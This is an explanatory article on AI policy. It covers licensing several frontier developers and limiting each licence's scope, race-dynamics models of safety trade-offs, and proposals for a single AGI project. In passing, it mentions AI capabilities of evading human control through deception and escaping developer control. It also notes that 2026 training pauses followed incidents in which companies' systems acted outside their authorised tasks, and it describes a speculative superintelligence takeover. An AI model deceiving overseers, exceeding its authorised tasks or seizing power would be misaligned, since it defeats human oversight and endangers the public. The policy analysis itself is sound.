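# Licensing several competing frontier AI developers and limiting the scope of each licence

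## What does it mean to license several AI developers?

Under proposals to license frontier AI developers, a company would need a government's permission to build or release the most capable AI systems. Governments already license airlines, power plants, drug makers and banks in a similar way. The idea drew wide attention in the US Senate in May 2023, when the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, endorsed it. A government could license several competing companies and limit each to particular activities, customers or markets. Writers on AI policy have mostly discussed the parts of such a scheme separately, and they do not always mean the same thing by "licensing".

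### Who would need a licence

A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Proposals often start by defining the models rather than the companies, though. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used "frontier AI" to mean foundation models (models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Their examples of such capabilities include letting a non-expert design and make a new biological weapon, and evading human control through deception.

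They wrote "could" on purpose, because nobody can reliably predict which model will be dangerous, and many precautions have to start before anyone knows. They suggested that regulators, as a first approximation, look at models trained with more than some very large amount of computing power. They left out narrow systems, such as a program that searches for toxic molecules, because more targeted rules would suit those better. They also admitted that their definition was too imprecise for regulatory use.

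A computing threshold ages quickly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power that runs it, and proposes that the law cover large AI companies instead of models or uses. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 combines criteria for models and companies. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover only companies that train very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI income or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

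Neither of these is a licensing scheme. Still, the company looks like the better unit to license if a regulator wants to limit what a licence holder does, because developers often replace their models and a limit on one model would lapse when that model was replaced. Anderljung and colleagues left the point open, noting in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the entity.

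### What sets a licence apart from other rules

A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The authority that grants it can refuse, suspend or withdraw it. Its scope is the activities, uses, customers and markets it permits. A licence condition is a duty or limit the holder must observe to keep the licence. With a driving licence, the scope might be cars but not lorries, and a condition might be that the driver wears glasses.

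Registration is much weaker than licensing. A company that has to register must tell the authorities who it is and what it is building, and can then carry on. Disclosure laws also require companies to publish or report certain facts. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind, which the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Even compulsory government testing is not licensing if the testers have no power to refuse permission. OpenAI proposed this arrangement in June 2026. Its proposal, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, called for a federal testing centre to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments".

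In certification, an outside body attests that a company meets a standard. It is usually voluntary, so a company can still trade without a certificate. Anderljung and colleagues thought certification would help build up the auditors and standards that any stricter system would need, but would probably not be enough for frontier models. A government could go further by making the standards compulsory and empowering a supervisory authority to fine or publicly name companies that break them. The authority would punish breaches after they had happened.

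Liability also works after the event, when a court makes a company pay for harm it has caused. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, makes the usual objection that nobody can pay compensation for a catastrophe on the scale some developers describe. That is a good argument for acting before the harm occurs, but licences are only one way to do that. According to Baker Botts's summary, Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model if it could foreseeably, and soon, cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Under that bill, a developer could release a model unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it, whereas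 a licence would require the developer to persuade the regulator before release.

### Permission to build and permission to release

Anderljung and colleagues described two stages at which a government might require a licence. A deployment licence would allow a developer to release a new model for wide use, as long as the developer continued to meet a set of safety standards. Similarly, a company may sell a drug only after proper testing. A development licence would come earlier and cover the model's training.

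Deployment is the more familiar place to intervene, but the authors gave several reasons why a deployment licence alone might not suffice. Someone could steal or leak a model before its release. Developers also tend to use a model on a small scale well before launch, with paid testers and their own staff, which blurs the line between development and deployment. And a company might never release a model, but instead use it to produce inventions that it then sells. A rule that applied only to wide release would not cover this internal deployment (a developer's use of its own system inside the company).

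Anthropic's model Mythos has since provided a partial example. Ball recounted in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* in April 2026 that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because of its skill at hacking. But Mythos had already found security flaws in important software, and Anthropic had set up a project with companies including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft to patch them. A licence for wide deployment might not have applied to any of this.

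A development licence could require security good enough to prevent theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that governments less often require permission at the development stage, but they found precedents. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing and fly under special restrictions. The US Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins to register, undergo security checks and accept inspections. A development licence would also let the regulator see what was coming and adapt its rules sooner.

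Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, an early legal analysis in the online journal *Lawfare*, added a licensing stage before training, for the computing hardware. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model in them and another to offer the model to customers. Smith noted that a government could also combine these into a single licence, or require only a deployment licence that depends on how the developer trained the model. The last option is simpler to run, but his analysis suggests that it could come too late, because a foreign state may have copied the model from a poorly secured data centre long before the developer applies to release it.

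Anderljung and colleagues did not recommend licensing for the systems of 2023. They thought it justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggested possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They also warned that early rules might lock in poor standards, that regulators without enough expertise might end up serving the industry, and that regulation can strengthen established companies. Some of the white paper's authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which would be obvious candidates for a licence. In a summary also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager said it was healthy to be suspicious of this. They expected the rules to reach only a "handful of well-resourced companies", because the computing power for a frontier model would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

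### The idea in Washington

The best-known call for licences came at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023. Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether AI tools should need licences too. Altman replied that his company had been calling for this, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. When another senator asked for specific reforms, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. He also proposed safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits.

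Altman was less definite about where to draw the line. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a threshold of computing power would be easiest, but that he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he was not thinking of the models available then, and that the need for licences would arise on the way to artificial general intelligence. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) made a weaker proposal, asking the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. The distinction above suggests that the choice between licensing and registration matters a good deal.

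The other witnesses disagreed with each other. The AI researcher Gary Marcus wanted a process like drug approval, in which a developer would have to make a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use) and outside scientists would review it. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, but when Graham pressed her, she agreed that some tools might need a licence.

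In September 2023 the subcommittee's two leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, announced a framework for legislation. The first heading in the text from Senator Blumenthal's office is "Establish a Licensing Regime", but the paragraph under it requires companies to "register" with an independent oversight body. Companies would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit those seeking licences. The text gives no grounds for refusing a licence. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* interpreted it as requiring developers of advanced general-purpose models to apply for and receive a licence, which is a natural reading of the heading but not of the paragraph under it. The framework also extended well beyond frontier developers,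 to models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year. In an analysis published in January 2024, Smith favoured licensing but worried about the details. He wrote that loopholes or an incompetent agency could leave serious dangers uncovered, while rules that were too broad or complex could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies.

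By May 2025 Altman had changed his position. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that he told another Senate committee it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. Tech Brew (2025) reports that he was objecting to a stricter requirement, government approval before release, but on either account his position had changed greatly in two years. The idea of licensing persisted, and by June 2026 Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* described the US government's control over new releases as licensing in all but name.

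### How many holders, and how much each may do

These 2023 proposals focused on the standards a developer should meet. None fixed the number of licences or gave different companies different fields. A regulator that wanted to shape the industry as well as keep unsafe developers out would have to decide how many developers to admit and how much each may do, and neither decision determines the other.

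| | Broad scope | Narrow scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **One holder** | A single national project may build frontier systems and put them to any lawful use | A single international laboratory may build frontier systems, but only for safety research |
| **Several holders** | Every company that meets the safety standards may train a general-purpose model and sell it to anyone | Three companies hold licences: one may serve hospitals, one may serve software firms, and one may only do research for public laboratories |

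The national project is what people mean by a "Manhattan Project" for AI. The international laboratory is loosely based on Marcus's suggestion to the senators that the world might need a neutral body devoted to AI safety, similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Altman's licensing agency would fit the cell for several holders with broad scope. The three companies with separate fields are hypothetical.

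A licence's scope is separate from how strictly the company is regulated. A company with a broad licence might face constant audits and heavy security requirements but be free to enter any market. A rival with a narrow licence might have lighter duties but be allowed to sell in only one industry.

The case for licensing more than one developer came up at the 2023 hearing, when Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration. Altman expected that only a small number of companies would be able to build frontier models. He thought a smaller number would be easier to monitor closely, but that consumers need a choice and the field needs different ideas. Marcus was more worried, and feared a mixture of technocracy and oligarchy in which a few companies shape what people believe through systems that outsiders cannot inspect. On that view, several licence holders are safer than one because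 none of them has a monopoly. But having several would not reduce the regulator's power, and Ball objects to licensing partly because he thinks it concentrates too much power over a technology with so many uses.

Competition can also make developers less careful. Marcus told the senators that competition in search between Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the partnership of Microsoft and OpenAI had forced Alphabet to rush out products and give safety less weight. He gave no evidence from inside the company, but his claim clearly describes what people mean by race dynamics, the pressure on competitors to cut safety work because being first brings an advantage. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint predicted that competitive pressure among developers and nations would grow as AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

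Limiting the scope of each licence might relieve some of this pressure, because a company that may only serve hospitals gains little by beating another to the software market. But the same limits would weaken the competition that made licensing several companies attractive, since a hospital unhappy with its only licensed supplier could not switch to another. The limits also might not stop a race to build the underlying model, because all three companies in the hypothetical case would still want to train the most capable general-purpose system they could, whatever their licences allowed them to sell.

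## When does competition between developers become dangerous?

Competition benefits customers because AI developers cut prices and improve their products to win business. Rivals also have the skill and the motive to find faults in each other's work. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a legal paper on cooperation between AI companies, Felstead (2025) cites a trial in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

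Competition can make products safer. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts or deletes the wrong files, so a company that fixes these faults will probably sell more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety work is hard to separate from product quality, and that fierce competition should produce plenty of work to prevent many kinds of accident. But it also argues that the leading companies neglect research into rare catastrophes. Such research takes time and money now, and customers can't see it in the product. Much of the loss from a catastrophe would also fall on people who had never bought anything from the company.

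Rivalry becomes dangerous where a company can get ahead by skipping safety work that its customers would not miss. Felstead quotes an earlier description of this as a collective action problem, in which all the developers would be better off cooperating, but each believes it would gain by not doing so. A small mathematical model helps to work out how the amount of safety they give up depends on the number of rivals and what they stand to win.

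### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which later papers on AI races still cite, models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety level, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 would have a 30% chance of causing one.

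When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions. A slightly more reckless team can overtake a more skilled one when μ is small.

A team that builds a successful AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The teams don't care who wins when *e* = 0, and they regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster when *e* = 1.

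Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. The authors thought this fairly close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams face the same choice, so in equilibrium they all pick the same *s* and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. (An equilibrium here is a set of choices that no team would want to change alone.)

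To find that *s*, let one team lower its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it on average, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The team therefore gains ε*se*/μ from its better odds. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases its own AI is now more likely to fail. This costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

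*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*ne*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. This agrees with the paper's result.

The number of teams does not affect how much a team gains from a small cut in safety. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win, but it is also more likely to have a rival just ahead that the cut would let it overtake, and these effects cancel out. More rivals do reduce the team's expected loss from making its AI less safe, because the team is less likely to finish that AI.

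With μ = 1, the formula gives these safety levels:

| Number of teams | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.4 | *e* = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |

Competition between two teams with the highest enmity has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, and competition between five has an 80% chance. If enmity falls to 0.4, five teams are as careful as two with the highest enmity.

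### What a licensing authority could change

Armstrong and colleagues did not discuss licences, so applying their model to licensing goes beyond the paper's findings. They suggested encouraging teams to merge, and reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims, but a licensing authority could act more directly.

The authority could issue fewer licences. At *e* = 1, going from five teams to two raises the safety level from 0.2 to 0.5, which still leaves a 50% chance of disaster. Issuing fewer than two licences would end competition altogether.

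It could also reduce the gap between what the winner and the losers get. When *e* is 0.4, a loser gets 60% of what the winner gets. Limiting the scope of each licence might narrow this gap, because a company with its own protected field would still have a decent business if a rival reached the frontier first. If *e* fell to 0.2, all five teams would choose complete safety and the authority would not have to turn any away.

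Narrow licences probably couldn't lower *e* that far, though. They would reduce the commercial part of the prize, but some people in the industry may care more about the rest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that key decision-makers appear to believe the winner of the race will decide humanity's fate. A guaranteed share of a market such as hospital software would do little to reassure someone who expects that winner to be a rival.

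A third possibility is a minimum safety level for every licence holder. Suppose there are five teams, *e* is 1, and the authority requires a safety level of at least 0.6. Every team would still prefer a lower level, so they would all choose exactly 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 40%. Each team would keep its one-in-five chance of winning, and its expected payoff would triple from 0.04 to 0.12, so the companies might welcome the rule out of self-interest.

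But they would also have a selfish reason to break it. If one team secretly cut its safety level to 0.4 while the others stayed at 0.6, it would double its chance of winning to about 40% and raise its expected payoff to about 0.16. The authority would therefore have to check compliance, but *s* is much harder to check in a laboratory than in a model because nobody can inspect a real AI system and read off its probability of causing a disaster.

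### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that requiring developers to reveal their progress could make a race between them more dangerous, though one might expect it to calm the race.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows its own skill or its rival's. If each team knows only its own skill, weaker teams take fewer precautions to compensate, and the paper's formula gives a 33% chance of disaster. If both teams know both skill levels, the chance rises to about 42%. A leader can be careful when it is far ahead, but has to take risks to stay in front when a rival is close behind.

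When enmity and μ are both low, however, it can be safer for teams to know each other's skill than to know only their own. Fewer licences are also not always safer, even in this model. When teams know only their own skill, adding more of them sometimes reduces the danger, because only the weaker teams take risks and, with many teams, the winner is rarely weak. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. At μ = 1, it rises from 56% to 72%.

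Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about information in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They modelled two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. If the firms can hide what they have built until they release it, slowing down together is harder, because a firm that secretly carries on can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

The two results are compatible, because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once. A team that learns its rival is strong knows how much to gamble, but has no later chance to cooperate. In the newer model, a firm that sees its rival slow down can slow down too. This suggests that a regulator might want to know exactly how capable each developer's internal systems are, but tell the other developers only whether everyone is keeping to the limits.

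Better monitoring can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), considers firms that can't be sure their rival is rational, because it might be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms might stop at once or race to ruin. In the moderate case, faster detection can tempt a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself, which prevents an early halt that would otherwise have worked. Stopping early makes sense again only if detection becomes faster still.

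### One winner and one prize

The 2013 model makes the strong assumption that whoever builds the first powerful AI wins and everyone else loses. Real developers release one AI model after another, and customers can switch. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models competition between countries, instead lets the winner's advantage vary from none to total.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applied a similar idea to companies. His model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A laboratory that arrives early is more likely to win the commercial prize, but not certain to. Each of three equal laboratories has a one-in-three chance, and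 a one-year lead over the other two raises that to 55%.

In Gan's main example, three racing laboratories get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53% with two racing laboratories and 81% with four or five. If a common rule set the same pace for all three laboratories, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. If the three still raced but arriving early mattered half as much, the chance would be 49%. Weakening the prize therefore reduces the risk in this model as well, by about as much as removing one of the three competitors.

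These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. When he started from 25% instead, a common rule brought the chance down to 3.8%, and racing was still far more dangerous. But less of the difference came from the contest for the prize, and more came from each laboratory ignoring the danger it created for the others.

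Safety minimums work less well in Gan's model. When he required every laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety research instead of 5%, the laboratories raised capability research from 50% to 75% of the total, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 53.6%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on pace, the chance would have been 4.1%. Armstrong and colleagues did not find this effect because in their model a team can gain speed only by giving up safety, so a safety minimum also limits speed. A licence that required more safety research but did not regulate pace might achieve less than their model suggests.

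In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assumed a fixed pool of resources for the whole industry and found that dividing it among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. They also found that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to lose, on average, from reaching artificial general intelligence. Consolidation improves welfare in some of the situations they studied, but not all.

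### When only one company holds back

Joshua Gans (2025) tested whether a single responsible developer could solve the problem by building artificial general intelligence first, in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, published in *Management Science*. He assumed, generously, that a safe version is possible and that some funders would give up profit to build it. In his model, the responsible developer sells only the safe product, while its for-profit rivals can also sell an unrestricted one. Gans concluded that the responsible developer could not minimise the harm from its rivals' unrestricted products.

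*Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, a blog post about OpenAI, explains the reasoning behind an earlier version of the model. A for-profit company with no competitors would sell both the restricted and the unrestricted product, and charge more for the unrestricted one. It can therefore earn more from winning than the responsible developer, so it will try harder to win. If the responsible developer wins anyway, a for-profit company will probably still find it worthwhile to enter the market. Competition then lowers the price of the unrestricted product, so more people use it. The responsible developer may therefore do better not to push hard for first place. The published article puts more weight on cost. In that version, the responsible developer does not pre-empt its rivals because it could hold back unrestricted products only by competing at a prohibitive financial loss.

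Gans's argument suggests that limiting one company's products may do little if others can sell what it can't. The limited company earns less, and its customers can go elsewhere. But Gans assumed that rivals were free to enter the market, and a licensing law would make it illegal to enter without permission. His argument is therefore a much stronger objection to voluntary restraint, or to a special condition in one company's licence, than to a limit on every licence holder. It would still apply to foreign developers that the law could not reach. Gans himself thought the result pointed towards a global, government-run project.

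Gan found that if only one of his three laboratories slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. That reduction would be well worth having if the numbers were right. But the laboratory that slowed down would give up much of its chance of winning the prize and would gain by speeding up again, so Gan did not expect a voluntary promise to last.

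### When companies might slow down by themselves

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh found that whether self-interested firms race depends on how much danger they face. When the danger is low, they race. When it is high, the leader stops at some distance ahead of what safety research can handle and waits, because a disaster would end its profits too. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can sustain itself, so a firm that expects its rival to race will race as well.

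This result is more hopeful than the one from 2013, but it depends on Fudenberg and Koh's definition of danger, which counts only the profits that a disaster would destroy. If an AI system helped somebody start a pandemic, thousands of people could die while the company that built it stayed in business, and firms in their model would treat such a risk as low. They noted that firms would find it easier to slow down if they took any of society's losses into account. On this view, regulators are most needed where a disaster would hurt the public much more than the developer.

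*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to deploy artificial general intelligence, is more pessimistic. In its model, a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which competitors deploy too early, rather than deterring them. The results probably differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other, pause and start again, whereas competitors in this race deploy early to get in before a rival.

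An older group of models addresses when regulation is worthwhile. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who follow safety procedures spend resources on them and advance slowly, while those who ignore them move faster but may lose everything in a disaster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) gives the range of disaster risk in which safety rules help in a short race of this kind. If careless work is *q* times as fast as careful work, the range runs from 1 − 1/*q* to 1 − 1/(3*q*), or from 50% to about 83% when careless work is twice as fast. Below this range, the developers as a group gain more from speed than they lose from disasters, and above it they follow safety procedures without regulation.

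A regulator that punished every shortcut could therefore do harm. The 2020 paper finds that in a long race with low risk, policy would have to encourage faster innovation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) finds that unconditional penalties can lower welfare in some short races, and proposes voluntary commitments to avoid this.

Few people would accept a 40% chance of disaster for the sake of speed. The thresholds are this high because, in the baseline model, a careless developer loses its own benefits and nobody else is harmed. If the public bore part of the harm, there would be a case for rules at a much lower risk. The warning about excessive regulation is still fair for AI uses whose failures mostly hurt the company responsible.

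### How people and companies have behaved

Experiments can test whether people respond to a race as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and asked them to choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moved a participant forward one and a half steps instead of one and paid more immediately. It also raised the risk that a participant who won or tied would suffer a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

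The results did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered beforehand. People facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a person's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data from 338 participants. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although that result depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

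Patterns found after the event need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. The participants also weren't running AI companies, and the risks they took threatened only themselves. Still, if developers react to each other in this way, one company's shortcut could spread through the industry even if nobody's view of the danger changed.

Leaders of AI companies say they would slow down if their rivals did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. "I think so," he replied, according to *Racing to Ruin*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

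A month later, Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is probably the most direct evidence of competitive pressure, since the company made its caution depend on how far ahead of its rivals it was. But it does not show that Anthropic went on to release a model it thought unsafe, and a company that wanted more freedom for other reasons could also have blamed its competitors.

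Frontier developers have sometimes paused work without waiting for anyone else, so competition does not always prevent a pause. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training that August, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. However, these pauses were short and covered only some of each company's work. They followed incidents in which the companies' own systems had acted outside their authorised tasks, and each company decided for itself when to resume. They are weak evidence of whether a developer would give up a year's lead.

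In September 2026 Amodei made a more ambitious proposal in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Fudenberg and Koh describe it as slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for such a slowdown.

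Amodei's essay set out three steps, according to a report that month by the news agency ANI: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company promised to slow down on its own. One would expect this from the race models, because a developer loses much less of its lead by hosting evaluators than by slowing down.

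It is also what we would expect from companies that wanted to look responsible without giving up much, and we can't tell from their statements which explanation is right. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of the proposals fear government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits. A company might well sincerely fear the race and also stand to gain from rules that keep others out of it.

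Later that month six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It does not cover how fast they develop AI. Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because each company still has as much to gain by going faster.

The companies might try to agree on a slower pace, but Felstead warns that American antitrust law could hinder this. He lists restrictions on output among the legal concerns, and thinks the mere possibility of an antitrust case may discourage companies from cooperating on safety. If the government wrote the same limit into every licence, the companies would not need such an agreement.

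## Why license several developers instead of one?

A government that wanted to stop AI developers racing could also replace them with a single project. Proposals include a national programme, an international laboratory and a single officially approved company. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued against leaving it to "oligarchs". However, nationalising the companies would not end the competition unless the government also merged them.

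Most of these proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). Writers usually use the term to mean AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.

### The case for a single project

A country's only project can pause without a domestic rival overtaking it. It also avoids the competition that makes developers less careful in most of the previous section's models. And its AI models should be harder to steal if it keeps them in fewer places.

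In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed making an international consortium the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Cloud-computing companies would enforce the ban, because they already track how much computing power their customers use, and governments would control the trade in advanced chips. Companies could still build narrow AI systems.

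The consortium's researchers would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and try to build an equally capable one that they could prove safe. They would move on to more powerful systems only if they succeeded. Otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough, which a company with competitors would find hard to do. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, also contrasts this approach with a race between corporations. The work would take place at one highly secure site, cut off from the internet, and staff would accept background checks and a ban on joining similar projects afterwards.

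Hausenloy and colleagues admitted that this might slow safety research, because a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress. They suggested that the consortium could instead be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would somewhat weaken security and control. They did not address whether governments would agree to the ban.

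The philosopher William MacAskill made a less drastic proposal in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. He wanted an international project to have at least a short-term monopoly on AGI, mainly because AI systems might at some point begin to improve AI very quickly, and being able to pause for even a few months at a time could then be hugely valuable. A monopoly could also hold back the most dangerous uses.

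MacAskill modelled the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founding countries. The United States could therefore block a release but not force one through. Members would need the project's approval to train any model using more than 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in the 2023 proposal.

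The project would pay one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. If it hired all three, it would be a single project only in the sense that one body owned the results and could tell everyone to stop. MacAskill tentatively thought this was the best feasible option, but he worried about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power.

A project that is free to pause may not do so. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, described the safety features that a project run by the US government would need, without taking a position on whether to create one. Technical staff and leaders could each trigger an emergency halt. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or reject the training of new models. Staff could take concerns to a dissent channel with the power to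 resolve them, and a representative would speak for them to keep them anonymous.

Much of this amounts to a licensing regime inside the project. The board would act as the licensing authority, but the same government would also run the developer. So a single project would still need somebody to judge whether a model is safe enough, and that person might find it harder to refuse approval.

### Who would control it?

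In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued that the main danger of a single project is the power it would give whoever controls it. They gave several reasons why a single project would have more power than any one of several competing projects.

A single developer would have more resources, and fewer people outside it would have the expertise and motive to expose misconduct. It would also have less reason to share its technology. Competing companies try to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money, whereas a monopoly can keep its best systems to itself. Hadshar and Davidson were considering future systems that could greatly increase what people can do, so they saw poor access as a serious loss of power for everyone else.

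A single project would probably also work more closely with the government. The president can give much more attention to one project than to five. The project would gain access to the government's other resources, and the two would become less independent of each other.

In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country. Hadshar and Davidson worried about secret loyalties, where somebody builds an AI system to serve a particular person or group without other people knowing. With fewer independent experts, these loyalties might go undetected. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate almost the whole economy, raise an army and disarm every other military power without bloodshed, though it acknowledges that this is speculative.

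If progress were that fast, having several projects would be a safeguard only if their capabilities stayed close. A company two years behind the leader could not do much to restrain it. Hadshar and Davidson therefore suggested ways to limit the leader's advantage. The government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also require the leader to sell its rivals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Either rule could be a licence condition, although selling weights would also create more places from which they could be stolen.

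A well-designed single project might avoid some of these dangers. Hadshar and Davidson suggested that it could be limited to training and safety testing, while private companies adapted its models and competed to sell them. There would then be one development licence and many deployment licences. But they pointed out that these limits would depend on policy, whereas competing companies have to offer good products to survive. A project that had already become very powerful might ignore the limits.

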